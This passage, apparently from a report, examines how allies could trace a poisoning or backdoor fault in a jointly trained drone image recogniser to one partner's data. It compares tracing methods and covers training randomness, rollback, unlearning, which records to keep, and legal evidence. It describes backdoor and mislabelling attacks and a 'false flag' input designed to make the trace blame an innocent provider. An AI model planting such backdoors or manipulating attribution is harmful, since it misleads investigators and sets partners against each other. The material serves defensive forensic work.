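In one test, the loss for the wrong label started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned a clean group of examples and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned the poisoned group, a difference that is easy to recognise. In a similar test, an older technique called the influence function found fewer than 69 per cent of the poisoned examples.

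Rose and colleagues designed their method for secure multi-party computation, in which nobody sees anyone else's data. The method scores each data owner by its few most suspicious examples, so a large number of good pictures cannot offset a few bad ones.

| Method | Test conditions | Result | What someone must have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues | Pooled data, nine combinations of attack and dataset, 1,000 mistakes for each | At least 98.4% of the examples it blamed were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned ones | All the training data, the model and the exact input |
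| Jia and colleagues | 40 or 100 participants, a fifth of them corrupt | 95 to 100% of participants classified correctly | Model versions and everyone's updates, at intervals |
| Rose and colleagues | Ten data owners, one to four of them corrupt | Over 95% of corrupt owners caught for a simple backdoor, but 0 to 50% for a subtle attack with correct labels | Model versions and a compressed record of each example's effect |

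The closest of these tests to B's buses is probably one by Rose and colleagues in which attackers mislabelled a group of similar images. The method identified 72 per cent of corrupt owners when there was one and 24 per cent when there were four, and it did not wrongly identify any honest owners. Failing to trace a fault to B would therefore be weak evidence that B's labels were sound.

None of the three methods was tested on a group as small as the alliance. Jia and colleagues sort participants into clusters of at least seven, and had to duplicate the scores in their 40-participant test because that test had only eight attackers. A could calculate scores for three allies, but could not tell from these experiments how high a score must be to be suspicious.

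Other methods trace the model's internal activity. *TraceFL* (Gill, 2023) identified the participant responsible for a given prediction with 99 per cent accuracy on image and text classification. *ProToken* (2026) explains why this is harder with a language model, which has already learned a great deal before the partners train it and generates each word partly from earlier ones.

An enemy might also try to mislead the investigators. Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone designs an input so that the trace blames an innocent data provider. The enemy would need access to the training data, but could cause a serious quarrel between allies. Shan and colleagues want reliable provenance records and a human check before anybody acts on an accusation.

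### Whether the results are stable enough for a court

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the images, so the same data can produce different models, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out. If investigators retrain once without B and the bus error disappears, it might also have disappeared if they had retrained with B.

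Investigators can deal with this by repeating the experiment. Suppose the error rate typically varies by 0.3 points between runs. An 18-point effect would be obvious at once. But in B's record for round 12, the number of mislabelled test buses rose from four to six in 1,000, or 0.2 points. They would need about 18 runs with B's data and 18 without to distinguish an effect that small from chance.

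Estimates have further sources of error. *f-INE* (2025) found that three standard methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that many estimators are themselves partly random, so researchers commonly average several runs. Scores also depend on the choice of test inputs. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), one kind of example had much higher influence scores than another, or slightly lower ones, depending on which 2,000 prompts the researchers had sampled.

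Scores for a whole source are somewhat steadier than scores for single examples, which helps when the question is which partner's contribution caused the behaviour. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) measured how well results agreed when researchers repeated the estimate. For influence functions, agreement rose from 0.85 for individual training tasks to 0.91 when they grouped the tasks by origin. But two methods can each give steady results and still disagree, because they define influence differently. After a strike, A's and B's experts could each choose a method that traced the behaviour to the other's contribution. The allies should agree on a method beforehand, including the number of runs and the test pictures.

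A large effect that independent investigators reproduce many times could be persuasive evidence. A single influence score is better used as a lead. If it points to B's pictures of buses and an inspector then finds 500 of them mislabelled, those 500 pictures are much stronger evidence than the score.

### Rolling back, and removing a partner

C can make its drones safer before the investigation ends. If the fault first appeared in version 9, C can go back to version 8, provided it kept a copy. But it would lose everything the recogniser had learned since, perhaps including how to identify a new enemy vehicle.

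Retraining without the suspected contribution preserves more. In Jia and colleagues' hardest case on small photographs, the method missed a tenth of the attackers. Retraining without the participants it identified still reduced the backdoor's success rate from 17.4 to 5.6 per cent, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly. In the bus example, removing either A's or B's data would fix the fault. The allies would surely remove B's, because A supplies 60 per cent of the images, but that choice would not show who was to blame.

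Unlearning tries to achieve the same result without retraining from scratch. *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) uses stored updates to remove a departing participant's influence two to three times faster than retraining. Some methods also provide a certificate showing that the new model is close to one trained without that participant (*Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, 2026).

If B left the alliance, it would have trouble checking that A had removed B's influence from the model. *EFU* (2025) observes that existing methods rely on the server to carry out a removal request, and proposes encryption to enforce it. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) finds that participants have no reliable way to verify removal. Cryptographic proof can be slow. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*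 (2026), one zero-knowledge method took between half an hour and almost seven hours on small image datasets, although the paper's own system was much faster.

Even a perfect certificate would cover only one copy of the model. C might still have version 12 on its drones, and A might have it in an archive. B can demand by treaty that they delete these copies, but investigators may need the archived one. The allies could agree to stop using old versions when a partner leaves, but to keep sealed copies until the deadline for claims has passed.

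### What to keep, and who may see it

An investigation would need these records:

| Record | What investigators could do with it |
|---|---|
| The drone's picture, the label, its confidence score and the version number | Reproduce the mistake |
| Every model version | Date the fault and roll back |
| Each partner's updates | Estimate influence without seeing anyone's images |
| The training images and labels as they were at the time | Retrain without one partner and look for wrong labels |
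| Random seeds, the order of the images, settings, software and type of chip | Repeat the original training as closely as possible |

A random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random elements of training. Without it, investigators can study what kind of model the data usually produce, but they cannot closely repeat the run that produced the model on C's drone.

Storing each round's model and three updates takes little space. At 100 megabytes each, they need 400 megabytes per round, or 60 gigabytes for 150 rounds. Secrecy is a better reason to object to keeping the updates, because an intruder who broke into the server later could steal them.

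*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that federated tracing methods typically assume that someone stored each partner's updates during training. Under secure aggregation, each partner would have to keep its own updates and record fingerprints of them in a tamper-evident log. *FedAttr* (2026) proposes a way to identify which participant trained a language model on watermarked documents without removing the protection of secure aggregation, but this would help only with documents watermarked in advance.

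A could also keep trust scores from the training. The defence in *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* gives every participant a trust score in each round. It flagged all 72 updates from corrupt participants and one of 288 from honest ones. An advantage of scores from before the strike would be that nobody had calculated them to assign blame.

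Most of these records would be classified, and D is not a member of the alliance. A joint team with security clearances from A, B and C could retrain the model in B's building, but the team would be investigating its own governments. D might trust an expert whom both sides had approved, if B agreed to admit one.

Cryptography could reduce what that expert has to see. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that lets auditors examine a model trained on secret data and checks that the audit covers the data and model the parties actually used. The expert could then calculate influence scores without reading B's files, though someone would still have to look at the pictures to decide whether the labels were wrong.

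If the allies refused all access, D could rely on the *Corfu Channel* judgment. The court accepted that a state may be unable to obtain direct proof when another state controls the territory where the events took place, and allowed it to rely more on inference. D could argue that the same should apply to a server that only A controls. But Britain withheld naval orders in that case on grounds of secrecy, and the court declined to hold the refusal against it.
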